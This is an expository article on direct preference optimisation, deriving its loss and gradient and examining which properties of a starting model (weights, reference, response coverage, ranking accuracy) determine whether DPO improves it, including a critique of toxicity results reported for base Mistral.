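# Which Properties of a Base Model Determine Whether Direct Preference Optimisation Helps

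## How DPO works and where the base model enters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, using an ordinary classification loss.

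Developers adopted DPO within months. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models partly trained with DPO or one of its variants, though he adds that several comparisons found reinforcement learning slightly better. He also thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data. If he is right, it is useful to know which properties of the initial model matter, and identifying them requires finding where the model appears in DPO's mathematics.

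### The models involved

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sets out this notation. The policy, $\pi$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

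A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues a prompt the way similar text usually continues, which may not answer the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example responses with the same next-token loss. SFT on instructions and answers is called instruction tuning, and it is the usual first step before DPO. The starting model is the model DPO begins from, whether base or instruction-tuned. DPO also uses a reference model, whose weights stay frozen. The reference model is usually a copy of the starting model. Hugging Face's open-source implementation uses such a copy unless the user supplies another model, according to its documentation, *DPO Trainer*.

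Papers on DPO sometimes use "base" for a model that has already been fine-tuned. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) report results for "Base" versions of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they fine-tuned those models on a chat dataset, UltraChat-200k, before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also ran SFT before DPO in all three of their tasks. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies DPO directly to the base Llama-3.1-8B in some runs and after SFT in others. In each case, the reference is a frozen copy of the model that DPO started from.

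### From preferences to a loss

DPO rests on an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

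Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation depends on this fact.

RLHF fits an explicit reward model to the labels. This is a language model, often the SFT model itself, with an added output layer that gives each response a score. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

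$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference.

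The best policy under this objective has a closed form. Take a single prompt, write out the divergence, divide by $-\beta$ and turn the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one logarithm, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ underneath. The lower expression is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, the normalising constant $Z(x)$, repairs that:

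$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$.

The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so the worse response is still more likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. With $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the better response gets nearly all the probability. But a response with zero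 probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, which is the extreme case of poor coverage.

RLHF uses this relation to go from a reward to a policy. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is expensive even to estimate. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

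$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\big[\log\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]-\beta\big[\log\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The two terms in $Z(x)$ cancel, and everything left is a probability that a language model can report. It remains to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, and to choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is then

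$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. An explicit reward model trains on the same loss, with its scores in place of DPO's log-ratios. The original paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* because the policy and the reference together define a reward, which DPO fits to the labels.

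Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response nonzero probability, a log-ratio of this form can express any reward function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Their theorem sets no condition on the quality of the reference, so in principle a poor base model does not prevent DPO from representing the right reward. If base models differ in how much DPO helps them, the difference must come from the policy that corresponds to that reward, which is still a reweighted reference, or from training a real network on limited data.

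### The gradient and its weight

For each pair, a DPO update needs the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups these four numbers by model. The policy margin is $\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the reference margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference, and the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected response the higher probability.

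The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. Applying the chain rule to the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\;\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

Each training step moves against this gradient. The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the implicit reward already orders the pair. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's reward is higher by 2, 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, and 0.12 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 2. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that its implicit reward orders wrongly, and less as the ordering improves. This weighting seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues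 also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one log-probability and lowers the other without such a weight, and on Reddit summaries it produced one word repeated many times.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses can fall during training, as long as that of the rejected response falls further. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the reward margin more by suppressing the rejected response than by promoting the preferred one.

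The reference model's parameters are frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and affects the gradient only through the weight. This is why Pan and colleagues describe it as a "data weight adjuster".

### Before the first update

When DPO training begins, the policy usually equals the reference, so the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 for every response to every prompt, and its logarithm is 0. Every implicit reward is therefore 0, and every pair has a gradient weight of exactly 0.5 and a loss of $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. The teaching site walkinglabs points out that this is why the loss in DPO training logs starts near 0.693.

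DPO's initial loss and the weight it gives each training pair don't depend on what the starting model knows. One model might give the preferred response a thousand times the probability of the rejected one, and another might do the reverse, but the policy margin and the reference margin cancel in both cases. Because DPO's reward measures only change from the reference, a model has no preferences in DPO's sense before training, though it may well hold information about which responses are better.

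Pan and colleagues regard this as a defect, arguing that near-uniform weights early in training prevent DPO from concentrating on the more useful pairs. They propose using a different reference to fix this. Even with equal weights, the updates depend on the network through the bracket in the gradient. Two base models given the same pairs and the same $\beta$ will therefore take different first steps, and that difference comes entirely from the bracket.

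### Three routes for the base model's influence

The full gradient is an average over preference pairs, each with a weight and a direction of change. The base model can affect the result through the pairs themselves, their weights and their directions.

The base model affects DPO partly by supplying the starting weights. These determine the direction in which the first updates move the policy and the side effects of those updates, because making one response more probable changes the probabilities of others. Two models that assign identical probabilities to a pair of responses may therefore change differently when trained on it.

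The base model also matters as the reference. Once the policy has moved, the reference margin affects the weight on each pair. A high margin keeps that weight high for longer, and a negative one lets it fall sooner. The reference also anchors DPO's optimum, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that results are sensitive to the strength of this constraint, and that a stronger reference model helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained.

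The remaining route is the supply of responses. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model itself generates two responses to each prompt, and human raters then choose between them. A base model that has been through SFT then shapes the very pairs that train it. Many projects reuse an existing dataset instead, and this closes the route or leaves it only partly open. The original experiments, and the plain DPO runs of Pan and colleagues, cover the range:

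| Experiment | Starting model, also the reference | Where the paired responses came from |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2-large after SFT on reviews | The starting model: four samples for each of 25,000 prompts |
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-J after SFT on human-written summaries | A different SFT model with similar training |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Pythia-2.8B after SFT on the preferred responses | An unidentified large model |
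| Pan and colleagues, "Base" | Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on UltraChat-200k | UltraFeedback, a ready-made preference dataset |
| Pan and colleagues, "Instruct" | The released Instruct versions of the same models | The starting model: six samples per prompt, of which a reward model picked the best and worst |

No SFT model was available for the dialogue task, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. They wanted the reference model to be closer to the unknown model that generated the data.

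The default set-up links the routes, because changing the starting model and leaving the rest of the code alone also changes the reference. The starting weights, the reference and the source of the pairs all differ between the last two rows of the table. Pan and colleagues were testing a new choice of reference within each row, so this doesn't weaken their argument, but a gap between the rows could not be attributed to a particular property of the model. The two protocols in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* have the same problem, because SFT before DPO changes both the starting weights and the reference.

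### Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and win rate

Studies of DPO report success in three ways, and the figures can point in different directions.

Ranking accuracy, as defined in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It depends only on the policy and needs no reference model or training, so it can be measured directly on a base model. It is biased against longer responses because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and preferred responses are often the longer ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a version that corrects for length, but they note that there is no clear way to sample text from the corrected probabilities.

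Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward, explicit or implicit, is higher for the preferred response. DPO evaluations usually use the implicit reward, so a pair counts as accurate when the policy's log-probability margin for the preferred response over the rejected one is larger than the reference's. When the policy is still an exact copy of the reference, every pair is a tie, so reward accuracy is uninformative.

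An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree. Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference margin be $-3$, so that the reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one. After some training, the policy margin has risen to $-1$. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response by $-1-(-3)=2$, so the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy. But the policy still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as probable, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy. The gradient weight has dropped to 0.119, which means DPO has largely stopped training on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". The slowdown is so pronounced here because $\beta$ is large. At the more common setting of 0.1, the same margins would give a weight of 0.45, and training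 on the pair would slow this much only if the gap between the two margins were larger. The two measures would still disagree at any $\beta$.

The reverse can also happen. If the reference margin is 3 and the policy margin is 1, the policy ranks the pair correctly but the implicit reward does not. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the orderings by implicit reward and by probability agreed only about half the time after DPO. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more useful than implicit reward accuracy for predicting what a model will write, because users sample from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference.

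Unlike these two measures, win rate is based on text that the model writes itself. A human or machine judge compares the model's response to a prompt with a baseline's response, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's. Chen and colleagues tracked win rate and ranking accuracy while training a Pythia 2.8B model with DPO. Both rose at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

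Win rate is the closest of the three to what developers want from DPO, but it is also the least standardised. It depends on the baseline, which for Rafailov and colleagues was human-written summaries in summarisation and the dataset's preferred responses in dialogue. It also depends on the judge. In their comparison with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning, DPO summaries won 47 per cent of the time when GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt, 54 per cent when the prompt also included concision as a criterion, and 58 per cent when humans judged. The human raters agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another, roughly two times in three. For an untuned base model, win rate also depends on how the model is prompted, since it may not answer a bare question. Rafailov and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt when they tested the untuned Pythia-2.8B on dialogue.

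## The claim that a base model must already act as a reward model

One explanation for DPO's uneven results is that it helps only if the model is already good at telling better responses from worse ones. This explanation comes from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), who ran more than 300 fine-tuning experiments for *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. They used four models from 2023: the base models LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7b, and an instruction-tuned descendant of each, Vicuna and Mistral-7b-Instruct.

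Thakkar and colleagues trained these models with either SFT or DPO on one of two datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between assistant replies, and BeaverTails contains answers to mostly harmful questions. Both datasets have separate judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness. To save memory, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, and QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights.

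The evidence for the claim comes from a toxicity test. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a benchmark of text openings for a language model to continue. Its original metric was a probability of toxicity from Perspective API, an automated detector, so higher scores were worse. Thakkar and colleagues used a different classifier with the opposite scale. According to Hugging Face's *ToxicityModel* page, negative scores indicate toxic text and positive scores indicate non-toxic text. In the page's example, which asks for insults to use against a brother, a polite refusal scores 9.612 and a list of insults scores −7.300.

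Before DPO, the two Mistral models were almost level on this scale, at 1.255 for the base model and 1.273 for the instruction-tuned one. DPO on BeaverTails drove them apart:

| Starting model | Preference data | Score after DPO on harmlessness labels | Score after DPO on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b (base) | BeaverTails | −3.701 | −9.375 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | BeaverTails | 3.520 | 2.170 |
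| LLaMA-1 (base) | BeaverTails | 3.364 | 2.098 |
| Mistral-7b (base) | HH-RLHF | 3.199 | 3.234 |

In the first two rows, base Mistral became much more toxic even when the labels favoured harmless answers, while the instruction-tuned version became less toxic on the same data. Base Mistral's scores on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BBH (hard reasoning problems) did not fall in these runs, so DPO had not simply damaged the model in general.

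Thakkar and colleagues suggest that base models are weak "inherent reward models". The reasoning seems to be that DPO has no separate reward model, so the language model has to serve as its own, and a base model does this badly until instruction tuning improves it. They first offer this as a hypothesis, but later, including in their discussion of the nature of base models, they treat it as established and use it to explain further results. They never measure how well base models work as reward models, so their only evidence for the weakness is the toxicity scores it is supposed to explain.

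The reward in DPO's own equations is zero for every starting model before training, as *From r to Q* (2024) also notes, so the hypothesis cannot be about that reward either. It needs some other sense of "reward model", which the paper does not specify.

### Results from the same experiments that do not fit

The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the hypothesis that being a base model makes DPO harmful. LLaMA-1 is also a base model, yet after DPO on BeaverTails it finished within 0.16 of Mistral-7b-Instruct on both sets of labels. Base Mistral finished well above its starting score when the pairs came from HH-RLHF.

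A defender could reply that competence varies with the data, and that base Mistral may be able to distinguish good responses from bad ones in HH-RLHF but not in BeaverTails. This is possible, but the claim would then be about the fit between a model and a dataset, not about base models in general. Testing it would require measuring the model's competence on each dataset separately.

After training on the HH-RLHF harmlessness labels, base Mistral's BBH score also fell to 0.149 and its MMLU score to 0.484. DPO therefore made the model less toxic but also less capable on this dataset, while on the other dataset it made the model more toxic without reducing its capabilities. A single quantity called reward competence does not obviously predict that pattern.

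Compression made a large difference as well. The score of −3.701 came from QLoRA, whereas with LoRA on the same data, base Mistral scored 0.641, only about 0.6 below its starting score. Compressing the weights might slightly weaken a model's ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points. Unstable training is at least as plausible an explanation, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would help to separate the two.

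The helpfulness labels may also reward compliance with harmful requests. BeaverTails annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, on questions that often ask for something harmful, so the more helpful answer may be the one that complies. A model that learned these labels well could become more willing to write toxic text, in which case −9.375 would partly reflect successful learning. This can't fully explain the result, because Mistral-7b-Instruct trained on the same labels and became less toxic.

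### Other differences between base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning changes much more than a model's ability to recognise good responses. Several of the other differences between Mistral-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct could produce the result even if both models recognised good responses equally well.

The most mundane is answer format. Chat models learn from conversations wrapped in a template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's request ends and the answer begins. A base model has had no such training, yet Thakkar and colleagues used instruction templates with their base models. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) show in *Zephyr* that DPO can work poorly without such training. They trained the same base model, Mistral 7B, in several ways and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. DPO without SFT scored 4.76, SFT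 alone 6.64, and SFT followed by DPO 7.00.

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models cannot learn from feedback at all, but their sample answers suggest a weaker conclusion. When asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, the model trained only with DPO answered correctly, in the same words as the model that had also been through SFT. It then kept printing empty template markers instead of stopping. A judge would rightly mark this down, but the failure was in ending the answer, and the model could evidently produce a good one. The comparison also has no score for the base Mistral 7B, so it cannot show whether DPO alone made the model better or worse.

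Part of the trouble may be specific to DPO's loss. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) trained base Mistral-7B directly on UltraFeedback with four preference methods. In dialogue, DPO and a close relative, IPO, did worse than SFT, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. All four started from the same weights, so the base model's knowledge of good responses was the same in each case. CPO's result is easily explained by the SFT in its loss, which includes ordinary next-token training on the preferred responses. KTO roughly matched SFT without such a term, using labels that mark individual responses as good or bad instead of comparing them in pairs.

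Instruction tuning also changes what a model is likely to write. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, and a base model may give most of them very little probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) attributes DPO's poor results on SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, to a mismatch of this kind. The paper calls its starting model a base model, but it was Llama-2-7B already instruction-tuned through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Further SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF reduced the problem. General instruction tuning was therefore not enough in that case, and familiarity with the particular kind of response seems to have mattered.

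More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that DPO is highly sensitive to where training starts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that DPO only fits the pairs it receives, and advises against using it when those pairs cover the possible answers poorly. Either account could explain why a base model and its instruction-tuned version respond differently to the same data, without assuming that the base model judges answers poorly.

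Another difficulty is that Thakkar and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, including a learning rate of 5e-5. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and Tunstall and colleagues used one a hundred times smaller for DPO. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Tunstall and colleagues updated every weight, while Thakkar and colleagues used LoRA, which normally tolerates larger updates. Still, a rate that suits an instruction-tuned model may be too high for a base model that has to change more. Thakkar and colleagues' list of settings also omits β, so it is unclear how tightly DPO held each model to its reference. Tuning both settings separately for each model would show whether base Mistral still collapses with better settings.

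### What the toxicity scores measured

Base Mistral's average of −9.375 is lower than the score of the insult list on the classifier's page. Harmless text can score above 9, so a modest share of harmless continuations would have pulled the average up. Either the model had become abusive in nearly all its responses, or it was producing text that the classifier handles badly. Repeated fragments and stray template markers are obvious candidates for such text, given what Tunstall and colleagues saw from the same base model.

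The classifier is small, with about 125 million parameters, and it learned from examples of toxic and non-toxic language. Its accuracy of about 92 per cent on two standard test sets is little evidence of how it scores incoherent text. The unchanged MMLU results don't establish that the model could still write coherently, because evaluators commonly score MMLU from the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model can preserve their ranking even when its longer outputs are incoherent. BBH usually asks for a written answer, so the stable scores there are somewhat better evidence.

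Other scorers have similar problems. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined completions that Mistral-Nemo-Instruct wrote for prompts from the same benchmark. Another classifier, Detoxify, gave a wide range of toxic completions nearly identical scores at the top of its scale. A separate problem is that Perspective API cannot score empty outputs. *GLaM* (2021) counted them as having zero toxicity, which makes a model that outputs nothing look safe.

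*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) tested DPO on OPT-350M, a small base model. After DPO on HH-RLHF, the share of its answers that a reward model classed as harmless fell from 42 to 36 per cent. This is only weak support for Thakkar and colleagues, because the test used 50 prompts, so the fall amounts to three answers, and the base model often wrote empty or irrelevant text, which can pass as harmless. The share of helpful answers rose from 22 to 46 per cent. A base model that rarely gives relevant answers can become both more helpful and more harmful simply by starting to answer. SFT alone did better than DPO on both measures, with 48 per cent harmless and 56 per cent helpful, although Pant gave SFT two passes through the data and DPO only one.

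A cleaner experiment is evidence against a general rule that DPO harms base models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT2-medium, a far weaker base model than Mistral-7b. They used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and plain continuations as responses, which avoided chat templates. GPT-2 generated both the preferred and the rejected continuations, but for the rejected ones the researchers pushed its internal activations towards toxic language.

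Toxicity on 1,199 of the benchmark's hardest prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, this time on Perspective API's scale, where lower is better. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.34. Lee and colleagues' task was much narrower than answering harmful questions, and their pairs suited the model unusually well. But the result shows that DPO can reduce toxicity in even a small base model when format and coverage are not obstacles.

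### Four meanings of "reward model"

Thakkar and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether reward competence matters, partly because the term could refer to at least four different abilities, and a model could have any one of them without the others.

Researchers could test any of them with much the same experiment. They would measure the ability in several base models before DPO, train each model on the same pairs with settings tuned for that model, and compare how much the models' own responses improve. A correlation would be weak evidence, since stronger models tend to be better at most things. Changing the ability in one model while keeping its format and likely responses the same would provide better evidence.

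In its simplest form, the claim means that the base model's probabilities already rank responses correctly, which ranking accuracy measures directly. The claim would gain support if base models with higher ranking accuracy before DPO consistently improved more, and it would fail if models that ranked most pairs wrongly improved just as much. Because DPO's first update weights all pairs equally, any effect of ranking accuracy would have to come through the direction of the updates or later in training. Lee and colleagues' success is compatible with this version. They built their preferred continuations from GPT-2's most probable token at every step, so GPT-2 probably ranked most of the pairs correctly from the start.

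A model might instead hold information about quality that isn't reflected in its probabilities. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Lee and colleagues trained one on more than half a million labelled comments, and it recognised toxic comments with 94 per cent accuracy from the activations of the base GPT2-medium model. The information also affected what the model wrote, since subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer cut toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 without further training.

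A much smaller and older model had an internal representation of toxicity, so it is hard to believe that base Mistral became toxic for lack of one. But recognising a rude comment is easier than choosing the better of two answers, so a test of the claim would need to probe for the preference labels themselves. The claim would gain support if probe accuracy on those labels predicted which base models DPO helps. It would be strong evidence against the claim if a probe could predict the labels accurately from a base model's activations, yet well-tuned DPO in a familiar format still made that model worse.

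The claim could also mean that training on preference pairs must teach the base model a reward that holds for new prompts and responses, even if the model encodes nothing about that reward beforehand. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) gives a reason to expect starting models to differ in how well they learn such a reward. DPO expresses its reward through the language model, so the quality of that reward depends on how well the model generates text.

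High reward accuracy on the training pairs would be weak evidence, since Tunstall and colleagues saw it become perfect after one pass through the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs, preferably with responses from other sources, is a better measure. One direct test would be to train explicit reward models from Mistral-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct on the same BeaverTails pairs. If both reward models scored unseen pairs equally well, an inability to learn the reward could not explain why DPO affected the two original models so differently. If the reward model trained from Mistral-7b were much less accurate, Thakkar and colleagues' hypothesis would look much stronger.

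Some base models can learn things from DPO that generalise beyond the training data. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) trained multilingual models only on English preference pairs and found that they became less toxic in other languages too. Most of its analysis of why this happens concerns mGPT-1.3B, a small base model. The study measured the toxicity of the models' text, not the accuracy of their implicit rewards, so it supports this version of the claim only indirectly.

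Finally, "reward model" might mean a model that can judge responses when asked. This is the everyday sense of the phrase, but probably the one least connected to DPO, which never asks the model to judge anything. Even instruction-tuned models can be poor judges. *Self-Judge* (2024) warns that they may judge their own responses poorly, especially on questions that need strong reasoning, and finds that giving them a reference answer helps. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Llama3.1-8B-Instruct chose the better of two continuations of a text only 45 to 56 per cent of the time across seven kinds of source, about the same as guessing. It tended to prefer the continuation that felt more complete over the one that fitted the context, and further training reduced the problem.

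A base model could do even worse simply because it doesn't treat the request as a question, so a fair test would put worked examples in the prompt. If the claim is right, models that judge better on that test should gain more from DPO. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct scored between 66 and 85 per cent on the same sources, but it is also far larger, so comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of judging ability. A better experiment would train one model to judge better, check that its ordinary responses had not changed, and test whether DPO then helped it more than it helped the original model.

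## How the starting model's own ranking affects DPO

A starting model doesn't need to rank preference pairs correctly for DPO to help, although the simplest version of the reward-model claim implies that it does. Chen and colleagues found, through both theory and training runs, that DPO mostly leaves the initial ranking in place. Yet models that rank most pairs wrongly at the start can still write better answers after DPO.

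When a model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, its error on that pair is the difference between their log-probabilities, measured in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7, so an error of 10 nats makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. The reference model is usually a copy of the starting model, so it has the same errors.

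### The ideal result of training

Chen and colleagues first work out what DPO would achieve with perfect data and perfect optimisation. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of all raters prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, and write $u=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards. The average loss on the pair, over all raters, is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-u).$$

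Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-\alpha$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)=\alpha$. At that point, the implicit rewards predict exactly the split among the raters. Solving for the policy margin gives

$$\Delta^{*}=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

They state this in Theorem 3.1 as a ratio of probabilities. The ideal policy keeps the reference's margin and adds an amount that depends only on $\beta$ and on how much the raters agree, so it corrects a wrong ranking only if that amount is larger than the reference's error.

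With $\beta=0.1$ and 80 per cent of raters in favour, the added amount is $10\times\log 4$, or about 13.9 nats. This turns a 10-nat error in the starting model into a correct margin of 3.9 nats, but a 50-nat error still leaves the policy wrong by 36.1 nats. A 60 per cent majority adds only 4.1 nats, and a 95 per cent majority adds 29.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 multiplies these added amounts by ten.

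Most preference datasets record a single label for each pair, so $\alpha$ is unknown. Setting it to 1 would make the ideal margin infinite, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's choice as unanimous agreement. They compared real models with the ideal on the Alpaca Farm validation set, which has several human votes on each pair. Four preference-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters ranked 40 to 42 per cent of the pairs correctly. The ideal accuracy calculated from the theorem was 93 to 99 per cent, taking the median over five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10.

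Those ideal figures look too high. At $\beta=10$, a unanimous vote adds only 0.7 nats, even though it is counted as odds of about 1,000 to 1. Zephyr's SFT version ranked 41.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, yet Zephyr's lowest ideal accuracy after DPO, over all five values of $\beta$, is 90 per cent. For both figures to be right, the SFT version would have to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.7 nats, which is unlikely for whole responses. The true gap between actual and ideal accuracy may therefore be smaller than the paper suggests, at least for large $\beta$.

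### How far the loss has to fall

Theorem 4.1 concerns how much training it takes to correct a pair. Let $c=-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so that $c$ is positive when the reference ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta+c)\big).$$

This falls steadily as the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ rises. The ranking becomes correct when the policy margin reaches zero, and at that point the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at or below that value. The table gives the thresholds for $\beta=0.1$, together with the gradient weight that the pair still has when the policy reaches them:

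| Reference's error | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

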